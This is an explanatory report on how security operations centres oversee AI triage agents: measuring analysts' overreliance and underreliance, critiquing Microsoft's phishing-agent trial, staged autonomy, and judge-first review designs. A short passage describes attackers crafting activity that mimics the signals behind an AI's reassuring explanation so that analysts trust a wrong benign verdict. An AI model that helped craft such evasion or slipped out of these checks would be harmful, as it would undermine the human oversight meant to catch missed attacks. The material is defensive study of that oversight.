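# Workflow designs for calibrated reliance in AI-assisted security operations

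## What does it mean to rely on a security AI to the right degree?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Detection tools send the team an alert when activity on a laptop, server or account matches a suspicious pattern. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and the team has to work out which ones. Triage is the first examination of an alert, and it ends when someone closes it or sends it on for deeper investigation.

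Security teams now hand part of triage to AI agents, which use a large language model to search the logs around an alert and return a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reported a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI in which 39% of respondents used AI in full production in their SOC and 55% of alerts were never investigated. The vendor has an interest in both numbers, but they explain why AI triage appeals to security teams.

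As a result, the analyst now judges both the alert and the AI's verdict on it, and can go wrong by accepting too many of the AI's verdicts or too few.

### The path of an alert

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested AI agents on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario. One rule, which fires when a network sensor detects two machines opening an encrypted connection, produced 276 of those alerts, three of which belonged to the attack.

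The alert goes first to the SIEM (security information and event management system), the central store for logs and alerts from all the tools. A filter may drop it there before anyone sees it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys research since 2015 on how alerts are handled from this point. It covers filters, models that rank the remaining alerts, programs that join related alerts into one incident, and language models that help at every stage.

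The AI agent gives its verdict at triage, after querying the SIEM for context on the alert, such as what else the same machine did that hour. Ndichu and colleagues describe response platforms that automatically close the alert, escalate it, or contain the threat, depending on the AI's confidence. An auto-closed alert is one that the platform closes without human review. Other alerts go into the queue of a tier 1 analyst, who in the simplest workflow sees the alert and the AI's verdict on the same screen. The analyst records a closing decision or passes the alert to tier 2, which investigates incidents.

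Wrongly closing an alert is worse than wrongly escalating one. If the AI escalates harmless activity, an analyst loses some time and then finds the error. A closed alert may get no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, so a missed attack can continue. Ideally, agents would search harder before closing an alert, but the five common designs these researchers tested ran about as many searches either way, and four of the five retrieved fewer records when they closed an alert than when they escalated one. When searches for surrounding activity returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result shows only that the particular search found nothing.

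Many filters learn from analysts' past decisions, so an attack that an analyst closes as benign can train the next filter to treat similar activity as harmless.

*Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025), a preprint that proposes a framework for analyst–AI trust, limits what AI should do without a person at each of four stages. At triage, the AI may make recommendations, but the SOC should avoid closing alerts automatically unless confidence is high. During investigation, the AI may gather and chart evidence. During response, a person approves any high-impact action, and afterwards no model retrains itself on the outcome without checks. The analyst should get an "evidence package" at each stage. At triage, it consists of the main signals behind the verdict, the data sources, an uncertainty flag and one quick check that could prove the verdict wrong.

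The framework is conceptual and includes no experiments. Its triage rule depends heavily on what counts as "high" confidence, and an AI's stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the AI is right. The framework lists that match among the things to measure but leaves each SOC to choose the threshold.

### Two rates

Calibrated reliance means accepting the AI's verdict when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the evidence allows. The qualification is there because some attacks leave nothing in the logs that would justify rejecting a benign verdict. An analyst can fall short in two directions, and each has its own conditional probability:

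- Overreliance rate = P(analyst accepts the verdict | the verdict is wrong)
- Underreliance rate = P(analyst rejects the verdict | the verdict is right)

Uncertain verdicts stay out of both, since they offer nothing to accept or reject.

Neither the overreliance rate nor the underreliance rate means much alone. An analyst who rejects every verdict has an overreliance rate of zero but is useless. One who accepts four verdicts in five without reading them will score 80% on overreliance and 20% on underreliance, and any other fixed rate of blind acceptance also gives two rates that add up to 100%. Only an analyst who can tell good verdicts from bad ones gets a lower sum. A warning banner that makes people suspicious of every verdict would therefore lower overreliance and raise underreliance without improving judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers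 measure reliance, accordingly uses a definition of appropriate reliance based on the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

Researchers often use narrower versions of the two rates. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and measures how often the person switched to a wrong answer or failed to switch to a right one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance even more narrowly, requiring that the person started with the correct answer and abandoned it for the AI's wrong one. These definitions exclude cases in which an analyst would have closed the alert as benign anyway, because the AI's benign verdict did not cause the mistake. But the narrow versions need a judgement from before the analyst saw the verdict, which an ordinary SOC does not collect. The broad rates are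 therefore the practical choice for operations, although they mix deference to the AI with mistakes the analyst would have made without it. Percentages based on the broad and narrow rates are not directly comparable.

### Ten thousand alerts a week

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a week, of which 100 are attacks. The AI calls 1,000 of them malicious and 9,000 benign.

| AI verdict | Attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
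|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 10 | 8,990 | 9,000 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,000 benign verdicts in the table, 8,990 (99.9%) are correct. The other 10 are missed attacks, which make up about 0.1% of the benign verdicts but 10% of the 100 attacks. Because attacks are rare, the AI can miss a tenth of them and still be right about nearly every benign verdict. An analyst who reviewed 100 benign verdicts a day would come across a missed attack about once every nine working days.

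These numbers are invented, and real ones vary enormously. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate the 10,000 alerts would contain a single attack, and an AI that missed a tenth of attacks would miss one every ten weeks, among some 90,000 benign verdicts. A miss rate of a tenth is at least plausible. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common designs, which missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of attack alerts, and a system of their own, which missed 3.1%. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts in that test came from two kinds of web scanning, so the figures may not carry over to quieter intrusions.

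The example also shows that a low overall overreliance rate can hide missed attacks. The AI gives 920 wrong verdicts, of which 910 are false alarms and 10 are missed attacks. An analyst who rejects every false alarm but accepts the AI's benign verdict on every missed attack has an overreliance rate of 10/920, or about 1%, even though all ten attacks get through. Security teams therefore have to compute the rate separately for benign and malicious verdicts, and for this analyst the rate on benign verdicts is 100%.

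### What accuracy and trust leave out

It is tempting to skip the two rates and ask how often the analyst and the AI together get the answer right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this as an outcome measure that bypasses overreliance and underreliance. The arithmetic shows what gets lost. Write *a* for the AI's accuracy, *O* for the overreliance rate and *U* for the underreliance rate. If every verdict is either malicious or benign, the accuracy of the closing decisions is

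a × (1 − U) + (1 − a) × (1 − O).

In the example, *a* is 90.8%, so an analyst who accepts every verdict scores 90.8%. A colleague who catches half of the wrong verdicts (460 of them) but rejects 460 correct ones gets the same score, even though this colleague relies on the AI very differently, with an overreliance rate of 50% and an underreliance rate of about 5%. Accuracy is even less sensitive among the benign verdicts, where catching all ten missed attacks instead of none raises it only from 99.9% to 100%. A script that closed every alert as benign would be right 99% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the AI.

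The same thing happens with composite scores in experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment from outside security, written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The overall score improved because people followed correct advice more often. A SOC manager who saw only that score might have bought the explanations to help analysts catch attacks the AI missed.

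Asking analysts how much they trust the AI is no better. Trust is an attitude, and it is only loosely related to reliance, which is what people do with the AI's verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments, many in medicine, and found similar gaps. In one dermatology study, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variance in reliance. In another study, radiologists rated the AI's advice as lower in quality but still relied on it. Even a questionnaire that predicted acceptance perfectly would not show whether analysts accepted the right verdicts.

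### Why analysts accept wrong verdicts

Over-reliance on an automated system is usually called automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, include cases where people over-rely on a system even when contradictory information is available. Psychologists were studying the problem in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. For SOCs, the standard reference is Tilbury and Flowerday's *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (2024), a review that narrowed 599 articles to 48. They warned that as automation grows, analysts become more likely to stop looking for evidence for or against what a tool reports. They mainly recommended that tools show their record over time and their confidence in each recommendation. In a companion article, *Humans and Automation*, they advised more automation for well-defined processes and less severe threats,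 with analysts in charge of the ambiguous ones.

Workload is the most obvious cause. An analyst can accept a benign verdict with a click, but rejecting it responsibly means repeating some of the investigation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people on an AI-assisted annotation task (not a security one). Participants corrected the AI's errors less often when a correction took extra effort or when they already viewed AI favourably.

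Anchoring works differently, and it can affect even an analyst with plenty of time. People's judgements shift towards the first answer they see. If the AI's verdict is on the screen from the start, the analyst may search the logs for evidence that fits it. Expertise gives only partial protection. Romeo and Conti report a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%.

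The AI's record also affects how much analysts rely on it. In the example, accepting a benign verdict is correct 899 times in 900, so an analyst who stops checking is responding sensibly to experience. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports this pattern in a simulated SOC. Participants who saw a run of correct recommendations early on often came to accept them almost automatically, while those who saw early errors kept overriding the AI after it had improved. Assertive wording also made people more likely to accept a recommendation, which casts doubt on the idea that showing confidence will keep analysts alert. The study is suggestive at best. Some participants were not SOC analysts, and the paper also states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some of them met the early errors. Perhaps the groups differed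 in what they noticed.

In security, unlike radiology, an attacker can deliberately exploit the analyst's trust in the AI. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* lists ways to do this, including malicious activity that imitates the signals behind a reassuring explanation. An AI's good record on ordinary alerts is therefore weak evidence that it will be right about an alert designed to look ordinary.

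### Where a team can intervene

Five workflow designs are meant to lower the two rates, each at a different point on the alert's path. Most share the judgement between analyst and AI, which analysts may resist. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts, who favoured either fully human or fully automated handling and showed little desire for anything in between.

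- Limiting what people review happens at the fork just after the AI's verdict, where the team decides which alerts go to an analyst and which close automatically.
- In a judge-first workflow, the change comes when the analyst opens the alert: the AI's verdict stays hidden until the analyst has recorded a judgement.
- Disagreement routing comes between judgement and closure, and sends the alert to a further reviewer if analyst and AI differ.
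- A sampling audit takes place after closure, when a reviewer re-examines a random share of closed alerts to estimate how many the team closed wrongly.
- Tracking the agreement rate uses the accumulated record of closing decisions to see how often each analyst sides with the AI, though agreement alone cannot separate justified acceptance from overreliance.

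## Should people review the alerts that the AI calls benign?

Almost every benign verdict is correct, so an analyst who reviews them spends most of the day confirming that nothing happened. But every attack the AI missed is also among the alerts it called benign. One way to reduce the work is to let the AI close those alerts and show people only the ones it calls malicious. Microsoft sells an agent that does this with emails that employees report as suspicious. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent examines the text, links and attachments, resolves the alert if it finds no threat, and otherwise leaves the incident open for an analyst.

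Under this "resolve-benign" protocol, nobody can reject a wrong benign verdict, so the team's overreliance rate on benign verdicts is in effect 100%. The protocol can still be the right choice if the AI misses very little, or if analysts would not have caught what it missed.

*CORTEX* (2025), a paper on triage by teams of AI agents, describes another system, AACT, that closes benign alerts by imitating analysts' actions and reportedly misses few attacks. A low miss rate like this needs checking against something other than the analysts' past decisions, which may include attacks closed by mistake.

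### How Microsoft tested its agent

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, reported a trial with 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft. Each worked through a queue of 25 reported emails and labelled every one malicious or benign, with no going back. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- Control (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
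- Aware (56 analysts) saw the AI's verdict on the task screen and could open its explanation. The emails that the AI called malicious came first.
- Blind (59 analysts) got the same order as the Aware group but no verdicts, and did not know that an AI had sorted the queue.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them to be attacks. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors for the analysts to accept or reject. To make a wrong benign verdict, Bono took a real attack, changed the agent's verdict to benign and replaced its explanation with one from a harmless email of the same kind. For example, an attack that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. The trial had ten wrong benign verdicts and five wrong malicious ones to draw on.

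Each queue contained one harmless email that the AI called malicious and one attack that it called benign. The AI correctly labeled the other four attacks and 19 harmless emails. Bono also told the Aware group that the AI was right in 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign ones, which matched its accuracy in the queue.

The pay scheme rewarded analysts for quickly accepting the AI's verdicts. Analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. Bono multiplied each analyst's percentile for points by their percentile for speed, then paid $85 to the top tenth, $70 and $55 to the next two tenths, and $35 to everyone else who finished in good faith. An analyst who accepted all 25 verdicts unread would have scored 35 of the 40 possible points, while the Aware group's results work out at about 33 on average. Bono discarded 13 responses that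 scored below 40%, but that filter would not have caught someone who agreed with the AI every time.

### More attacks found per minute

Nobody in the trial worked under the resolve-benign protocol. The Aware group reviewed all 25 emails, and Bono later calculated the protocol's hypothetical results by combining the analysts' judgements on the five emails that the AI called malicious with the AI's verdicts on the other 20.

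On this calculation, the Aware group found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute of analyst time as the Control group. This ratio is for a perfect agent and the original mix of emails, about 12% of which were attacks. It falls to 5.0 if the agent is 80% accurate, to 4.0 if a fifth of the emails are attacks, and to 3.1 if both are true. Depending on the scenario, between 78% and 87% of the gain came from the shorter queue and the rest from the verdicts and explanations. The queue's large contribution is expected, because if 12% of reported emails are attacks, a perfect filter raises the proportion of attacks in the analyst's queue more than eightfold.

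The productivity measure has a gap, however. For the Aware group it is

attacks found per minute = π × α / T,

where π is the share of malicious verdicts that are correct, α is the share of those attacks that the analyst confirms, and T is the average time per email. The share of attacks that the agent misses does not appear anywhere. An agent that flagged only the week's most blatant attack and closed all the others would do very well.

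Missed attacks lower recall, the share of all attacks that someone catches. Recall was 79% in the Control group and 88% under resolve-benign with a perfect agent. With an agent that misses a fifth of attacks, recall under resolve-benign was 70%. It could not have exceeded 80%, because the agent had already closed the alerts for the missed fifth. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimated the loss at 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.497), and took the results to mean that the productivity gains did not reduce protection.

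That is too strong, because the trial was too small to show that recall held up. One of its research questions was whether recall would stay within a narrow band around the manual baseline, for example 3 points either way, and the estimated loss of 4 points is outside that band. The 95% interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8.

### Did the analysts rubber-stamp the verdicts?

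Because the Aware group reviewed everything, the trial also shows how seeing a verdict changes people's judgement. The table gives the share of Aware analysts who agreed with each kind of verdict, and the share of Control analysts who reached the same judgement without seeing the verdict.

| AI verdict | Aware | Control | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | 6 |
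| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 |
| Benign, correct | 86% | 65% | 21 |
| Benign, wrong | 46% | 17% | 29 |

The last row shows the trial's most important result. When the AI wrongly called an attack benign, 46% of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those who worked without it. Each analyst had only one such email, but the 95% interval on the difference, about 12 to 46 points, still excludes zero.

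For wrong malicious verdicts, the difference was only 6 points (p = 0.568). Bono concluded that analysts were not rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts, and 46% of the Aware group did reject the wrong verdict. But with only 56 answers in one group and 52 in the other, the study cannot rule out a weaker tendency to defer to the agent. The interval for the difference is roughly −13 to +25 points, and an effect of 25 points would be almost as bad as the one on benign verdicts. The wrong malicious verdicts also involved only five different emails, so one odd email could have changed the result.

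Analysts may not have treated the two kinds of verdict differently. The 29-point and 6-point effects differ by 23 points, with an interval of about −2 to +48 if the two are independent. The trial provides some support for Bono's reading but does not establish it.

Bono's other evidence is that the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the Control group. The published table of times has inconsistent units. It gives the Aware group 2.8 seconds per malicious email and 1.8 seconds per harmless one, but 50.5 seconds for the "full corpus". The figures make sense if all three are in minutes and the last is the total for the queue, since five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 minutes each take 50 minutes. The same calculation for the Control group gives 57.5 minutes, close to the published 56.9.

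Even with the units clarified, the extra time is weak evidence of careful checking. Most of the attacks came early in the Aware group's queue, when analysts were still getting used to the task and probably worked more slowly anyway. The Blind group saw the alerts in the same order without the verdicts, so its times would help distinguish careful checking from unfamiliarity with the task, but Bono reported times only for the Aware and Control groups.

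The sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates shows how well analysts told correct verdicts from wrong ones, with a lower sum being better. Among emails that the AI called malicious, the Aware group accepted 54% of the wrong verdicts and rejected 12% of the correct ones, a total of 66. The Control group's unaided judgements also give 66 (48 plus 18). Among emails that the AI called benign, the totals are 60 for Aware and 52 for Control, a difference that could easily be chance. So the verdicts and explanations made analysts more likely to agree with the AI, but there is no sign that they helped analysts tell correct verdicts from wrong ones.

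### How costly does a missed attack have to be?

Agreeing with the AI's benign verdicts also reduces false alarms. The Control group called 35% of the ordinary harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% for the Aware group. Whether the Aware group's trade-off was worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does. The calculation below, which is not Bono's, applies the trial's rates to the 20 emails in each queue that the AI called benign, 19 of them harmless and one an attack. It also adds the option of accepting every verdict without reading the emails. Each harmless email that the analyst clears earns one point.

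| Way of working | Harmless emails cleared | Attacks caught | Points if an attack is worth 4 | Worth 10 | Worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 16.3 | 0.54 | 18.5 | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| Control | 12.4 | 0.83 | 15.7 | 20.7 | 29.0 |
| Accept every verdict | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

If an attack is worth 4 points, as in the trial, the best policy is not to review these emails. Reviewing them with the verdict on screen becomes worthwhile once an attack is worth about 5 points. The Control group overtakes the Aware group only when an attack is worth about 14 points, and sampling error in the 29-point difference alone means that threshold could be anywhere from 9 to 32.

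A successful phishing email can give an attacker a working password, so treating one as worse than 14 false alarms seems reasonable. But the trial made missed attacks unusually common, at one in every 20 benign verdicts, compared with one in every 900 in the ten-thousand-alert example. If analysts behaved the same way in that example, a missed attack would have to be as bad as about 230 false alarms before review with a visible verdict was worthwhile, and as bad as about 650 before unaided review was better than review with a visible verdict.

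Reading the emails also takes time. At 1.8 minutes each, 900 emails take 27 hours, so an analyst who catches 54% of missed attacks would need about 50 hours of reading to catch one. In the trial's queue, it took a little over an hour. The case for resolve-benign therefore depends far more on how often the agent misses attacks than on what analysts do. That rate cannot be estimated from the trial, because Bono set it by hand.

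### Reviewing an email after seeing the verdict

Bono concluded more firmly that having analysts review emails the agent has called benign adds little protection, because the analysts are likely to agree with the agent anyway. On this view, resolve-benign best balances productivity and protection.

The trial's results suggest a bigger benefit than that. If the agent misses a fifth of attacks, resolve-benign catches 70% of all attacks. Having the Aware group also review the benign verdicts would raise that to about 81%, because the group still caught 54% of the attacks the agent missed. The gain shrinks towards zero as the agent improves, and Bono rightly says that the protocol works better with an agent that misses less. But a gain of 11 points is hardly negligible for an agent as fallible as the one the trial simulated.

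However, the trial tested only reviews in which the analyst had already seen the AI's answer. The Control group, which did not see it, caught 83% of the same attacks. So people may have added little because the screen showed them the AI's verdict first. If a SOC hid the verdict until the analyst had made a judgement, as judge-first workflows do, reviewing benign alerts might catch many more attacks. But analysts would also raise false alarms, as the Control group did. A SOC also could not just remove the labels from a queue of benign verdicts, because analysts would soon work out that the AI had called every alert in it benign.

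The 83% figure may also be too optimistic. The real agent had correctly identified every attack in the sample, and Bono only pretended that it had missed some. An email that does fool the agent may also be harder for people to recognize as an attack.

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent and benefits if customers believe they can stop reviewing its benign verdicts. Ndichu and colleagues' survey of alert screening classes an earlier randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot as vendor or preprint evidence, separate from peer-reviewed studies with analysts in real operations. Bono's trial belongs in the same category. To Bono's credit, the paper reports the 46% figure, though a smaller one would have suited Microsoft better.

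### Letting the AI earn permission to close alerts

Staged autonomy is a middle option between reviewing every alert the AI calls benign and letting the AI close them all from the first day. The AI starts with no power to close alerts and gains it step by step. Most sources on this subject are proposals and vendor descriptions, with very little measurement.

Teams usually start with a silent trial, or shadow mode, in which the AI gives verdicts on live alerts while analysts work as before, and then compare the two sets of judgements. In *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026) proposed moving from a proof of concept through shadow mode to limited production, with a review board deciding on each promotion. Before shadow mode, the team replays historical data and runs exercises with staged attacks. Their framework covers AI-written database queries,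 which are less risky than closing alerts, and they state that they have not shown it to be effective in production.

A silent run takes a long time because the team can find missed attacks only when attacks occur. An AI that misses 5% of attacks still has about a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row, so a SOC that wants to be reasonably confident that its AI misses fewer than 5% needs about 59 attacks with no misses. At one attack a week, that takes more than a year. If the SOC judges the AI by its analysts' closing decisions, an attack that both the analyst and the AI overlook counts as a correct verdict.

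After the silent run, the SOC can grant permission for one alert type at a time. For example, Microsoft has extended its phishing agent to some cloud and identity alerts, such as signs of cryptocurrency mining in a container or a password-guessing campaign against many accounts, and administrators can turn each type on or off. The email version is generally available, while the cloud and identity versions are still in preview. Bono's trial covered only email, so a SOC that turns on the other types needs its own evidence for them.

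Corrections from analysts are unlikely to fill that gap. Microsoft lets analysts change a classification and use the change to teach the agent, but currently only for email alerts. Analysts work mainly on the incidents that the agent leaves open, so most of their corrections will be about false alarms. They can correct a missed attack only if someone rechecks an alert that the agent has already resolved.

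Konfirmity's *The machine proposes, the analyst decides* describes a stricter scheme. The vendor's system may close alerts of a given type for a given client only after it has built up a good record on them. Until then, it logs what it would have done without closing the alert. The system's authority over that alert type rises when an analyst confirms one of these decisions and falls when an analyst overturns one. The review changes only this authority score, so an analyst who wants to reopen an alert has to do so separately. Konfirmity gives no measured results.

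Writing down decisions before acting on them is a good idea because people can then check them. But a score based on how often reviewers confirm the AI's decisions could be almost the same for a perfect AI and one that misses attacks. If reviewers saw the AI's decision first and behaved like Microsoft's Aware group, they would reject 14% of correct benign verdicts and 54% of wrong ones. They would therefore overturn 14% of a perfect AI's benign verdicts, and 16% for an AI with one missed attack in every 20 benign verdicts. An AI that was missing attacks could then be allowed to close alerts because its reviewers relied on it too much.

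### Taking permission away

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, proposed a formula for how much freedom an AI should have. Autonomy A runs from 0 (people do everything) to 1 (the AI acts alone):

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T).

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk, T is trust in the AI, and the two λs are weights. Trust is a weighted average of how well the AI explains itself, how well it has performed, and how certain it is. When performance falls, trust falls, which lowers autonomy. Mohsin and colleagues divide the scale into five levels, from manual work at level 0 to full autonomy at level 4.

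The formula has some odd consequences. With both weights at one half, and complexity and risk both at 0.8, raising trust from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts autonomy from 0.60 to 0.92, in the fully autonomous range. At complete trust, risk has no effect. A more persuasive explanation also raises autonomy, even if the AI is no more accurate. And because the formula uses averages, one missed attack among thousands of correct verdicts would barely change the result. A SOC that wants autonomy to end after a serious miss would do better with a simple rule, such as returning an alert type to human review after any confirmed missed attack until someone has found the cause.

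Mohsin and colleagues also tried staged autonomy in a case study. Their assistant, CyberAlly, is a language model adapted for security work and connected to the alert systems of a simulated maritime port. In the project's exercises, ten defenders faced four attackers, who targeted depth sensors in the shipping channel, a conveyor belt for loading ore, and a driverless train. CyberAlly archived the alerts it classified as benign and passed suspicious ones to the defenders. At first, people checked every alert it flagged. As its classifications proved reliable, they let it handle routine alerts with less supervision and eventually isolate machines under set rules.

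Mohsin and colleagues report large improvements. The share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. But the case study has no control group, so practice and familiarity with the exercises could account for some of the improvement. Mohsin and colleagues also give no rate of missed attacks, saying only that misclassifications were rare. That rate matters most for a system that archives alerts, because an assistant can halve false positives either by recognising harmless activity or by archiving more of everything, including attacks.

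### Handing over when evidence is missing

A SOC can also make the AI's permission to close alerts depend on the evidence. D3 Security's *What happens when an AI analyst is wrong?* describes a product that never closes an alert on weak or missing evidence. If a data source goes down, the system retries and then passes the alert to a person with a note of what is missing. This is a vendor's account of its own design, again without results, but the principle is sound.

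Tsegai and colleagues built a similar system, which in tests missed far fewer attacks than the five common designs. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. Another, which does not share the first agent's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge then decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. If something important is missing, the judge orders another round of searches.

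Having a separate judge review the agent's verdict seems to matter. In one of the common designs, an agent that reviewed its own verdicts corrected 16 wrong ones but turned 79 correct ones into errors. The separate judge corrected 31 wrong proposals and changed no correct ones to wrong. A SOC should therefore not expect much from telling the AI to double-check itself before it closes an alert.

The extra caution sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% under the common designs. But 18% of the alerts in the test were attacks, and the published scores imply that only about 12 of the roughly 230 escalated alerts were harmless. The share going to analysts might be much lower where attacks are rare. It is hard to say how much lower, because three detection rules produced 981 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, and real networks are more varied. The test had no human analysts, so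 it shows how much an AI can improve before it closes an alert, but not what people would have caught.

### Reducing review without removing it

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a large medical trial that took a middle course. It randomised about 106,000 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which an AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read it and marked suspicious areas for them. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without), and the radiologists had less reading to do.

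The AI in that trial decided how much human attention each case got, but every case got some. The result is therefore poor support for resolve-benign, under which most alerts get none. A SOC could copy the Swedish arrangement by having one analyst look briefly at benign verdicts and keeping longer investigations for the rest, although at thousands of alerts a week even brief looks would take a lot of analyst time. The Swedish researchers could also count their misses, because an undetected cancer usually becomes apparent within a couple of years. An attacker whose alert the AI has closed may deliberately stay hidden indefinitely, so a SOC has to recheck closed alerts to learn what it missed.

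## Does judging an alert before seeing the AI's verdict reduce overreliance?

In the Microsoft phishing trial, analysts who worked without the AI's verdicts caught more of the attacks it missed. But the trial did not test whether withholding the verdict until the analyst has decided helps, because Bono's Control and Blind groups never saw a verdict. In a judge-first workflow, analysts see the verdict after deciding and can still defer to it.

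Most of the evidence comes from medicine and online experiments with the general public. People who judge first, or are prompted to think in a similar way, usually follow wrong advice less often. They also tend to follow correct advice less often, so their overall accuracy hardly changes.

### How a judge-first workflow runs

Take an alert about a sign-in from a country where the employee has never worked.

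1. The analyst opens the alert and sees the evidence: the sign-in record, the device, the employee's recent activity and anything else the AI agent has retrieved. The verdict, the AI's confidence and its explanation stay hidden.
2. The analyst records a judgement of malicious or benign and rates their confidence in it, say from 1 to 5.
3. The system locks that entry, then reveals the verdict and the explanation.
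4. The analyst keeps the judgement or revises it, and the result becomes the closing decision.
5. The system logs both judgements and the time of each.

An analyst's first judgement, which an ordinary SOC doesn't record, helps separate deference to the AI from mistakes the analyst would have made anyway. If the sign-in was an attack that the AI called benign, only an analyst who first called it malicious and then changed to benign deferred to the AI. The confidence rating helps show how worrying the change is, because abandoning a judgement rated 5 is worse than abandoning a guess.

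Step 2 is the weak point because nothing forces the analyst to make a real first judgement. Attacks are rare, so an analyst who enters "benign" every time without reading the alert will nearly always be right. Worse, when the AI wrongly calls an attack benign, the analyst's entry matches the verdict, and nothing prompts a second look. A SOC can make it harder to enter a judgement without reading by asking the analyst to name the piece of evidence that decided it, but that takes more time.

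### Other ways to hold the verdict back

Judging an alert before seeing the AI's verdict is what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick, habitual decision and makes the person think. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Some forcing functions are gentler than judging first.

| Design | What the analyst sees first | Independent judgement on record | Main weakness |
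|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first | Evidence | Yes | The first judgement may be a placeholder |
| Verdict on request | Evidence and a button | Only if the SOC asks for one | The analyst can click at once |
| Delayed verdict | Evidence and a waiting message | No | The analyst can wait without thinking |
| Evidence summary without a conclusion | A summary written by the AI | The closing decision itself | The choice of evidence may favour one answer |

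The evidence summary is attractive for a SOC because it keeps most of the time that AI saves. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a deployment that divides the work in a similar way. Its researchers worked inside a SOC and saw analysts repeatedly collecting evidence from several systems for each alert. They built an AI companion that gathers the evidence and drafts the report but leaves the final decision to the analyst. Experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months of the study. However, a drafted report can easily contain or imply a verdict, so a SOC that wants analysts to judge independently has to make sure the draft does neither.

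Some experimental evidence supports leaving out the AI's conclusion. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, participants kept to their original, unbiased decisions.

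Holding back part of the AI's answer does not always help. In an experiment by de Jong and colleagues, cited in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but worked less well than complete solutions.

### The experiment that brought forcing to AI advice

Later work on forcing and AI usually starts from the experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The paper cites an earlier study by Green and Chen (2019) in which people did better when they answered before seeing an AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues studied this approach alongside other forcing designs and measured overreliance directly.

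The task was about nutrition, not security. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the starchy ingredient and suggested replacing a different one, so participants could in principle catch the error by looking at the photograph.

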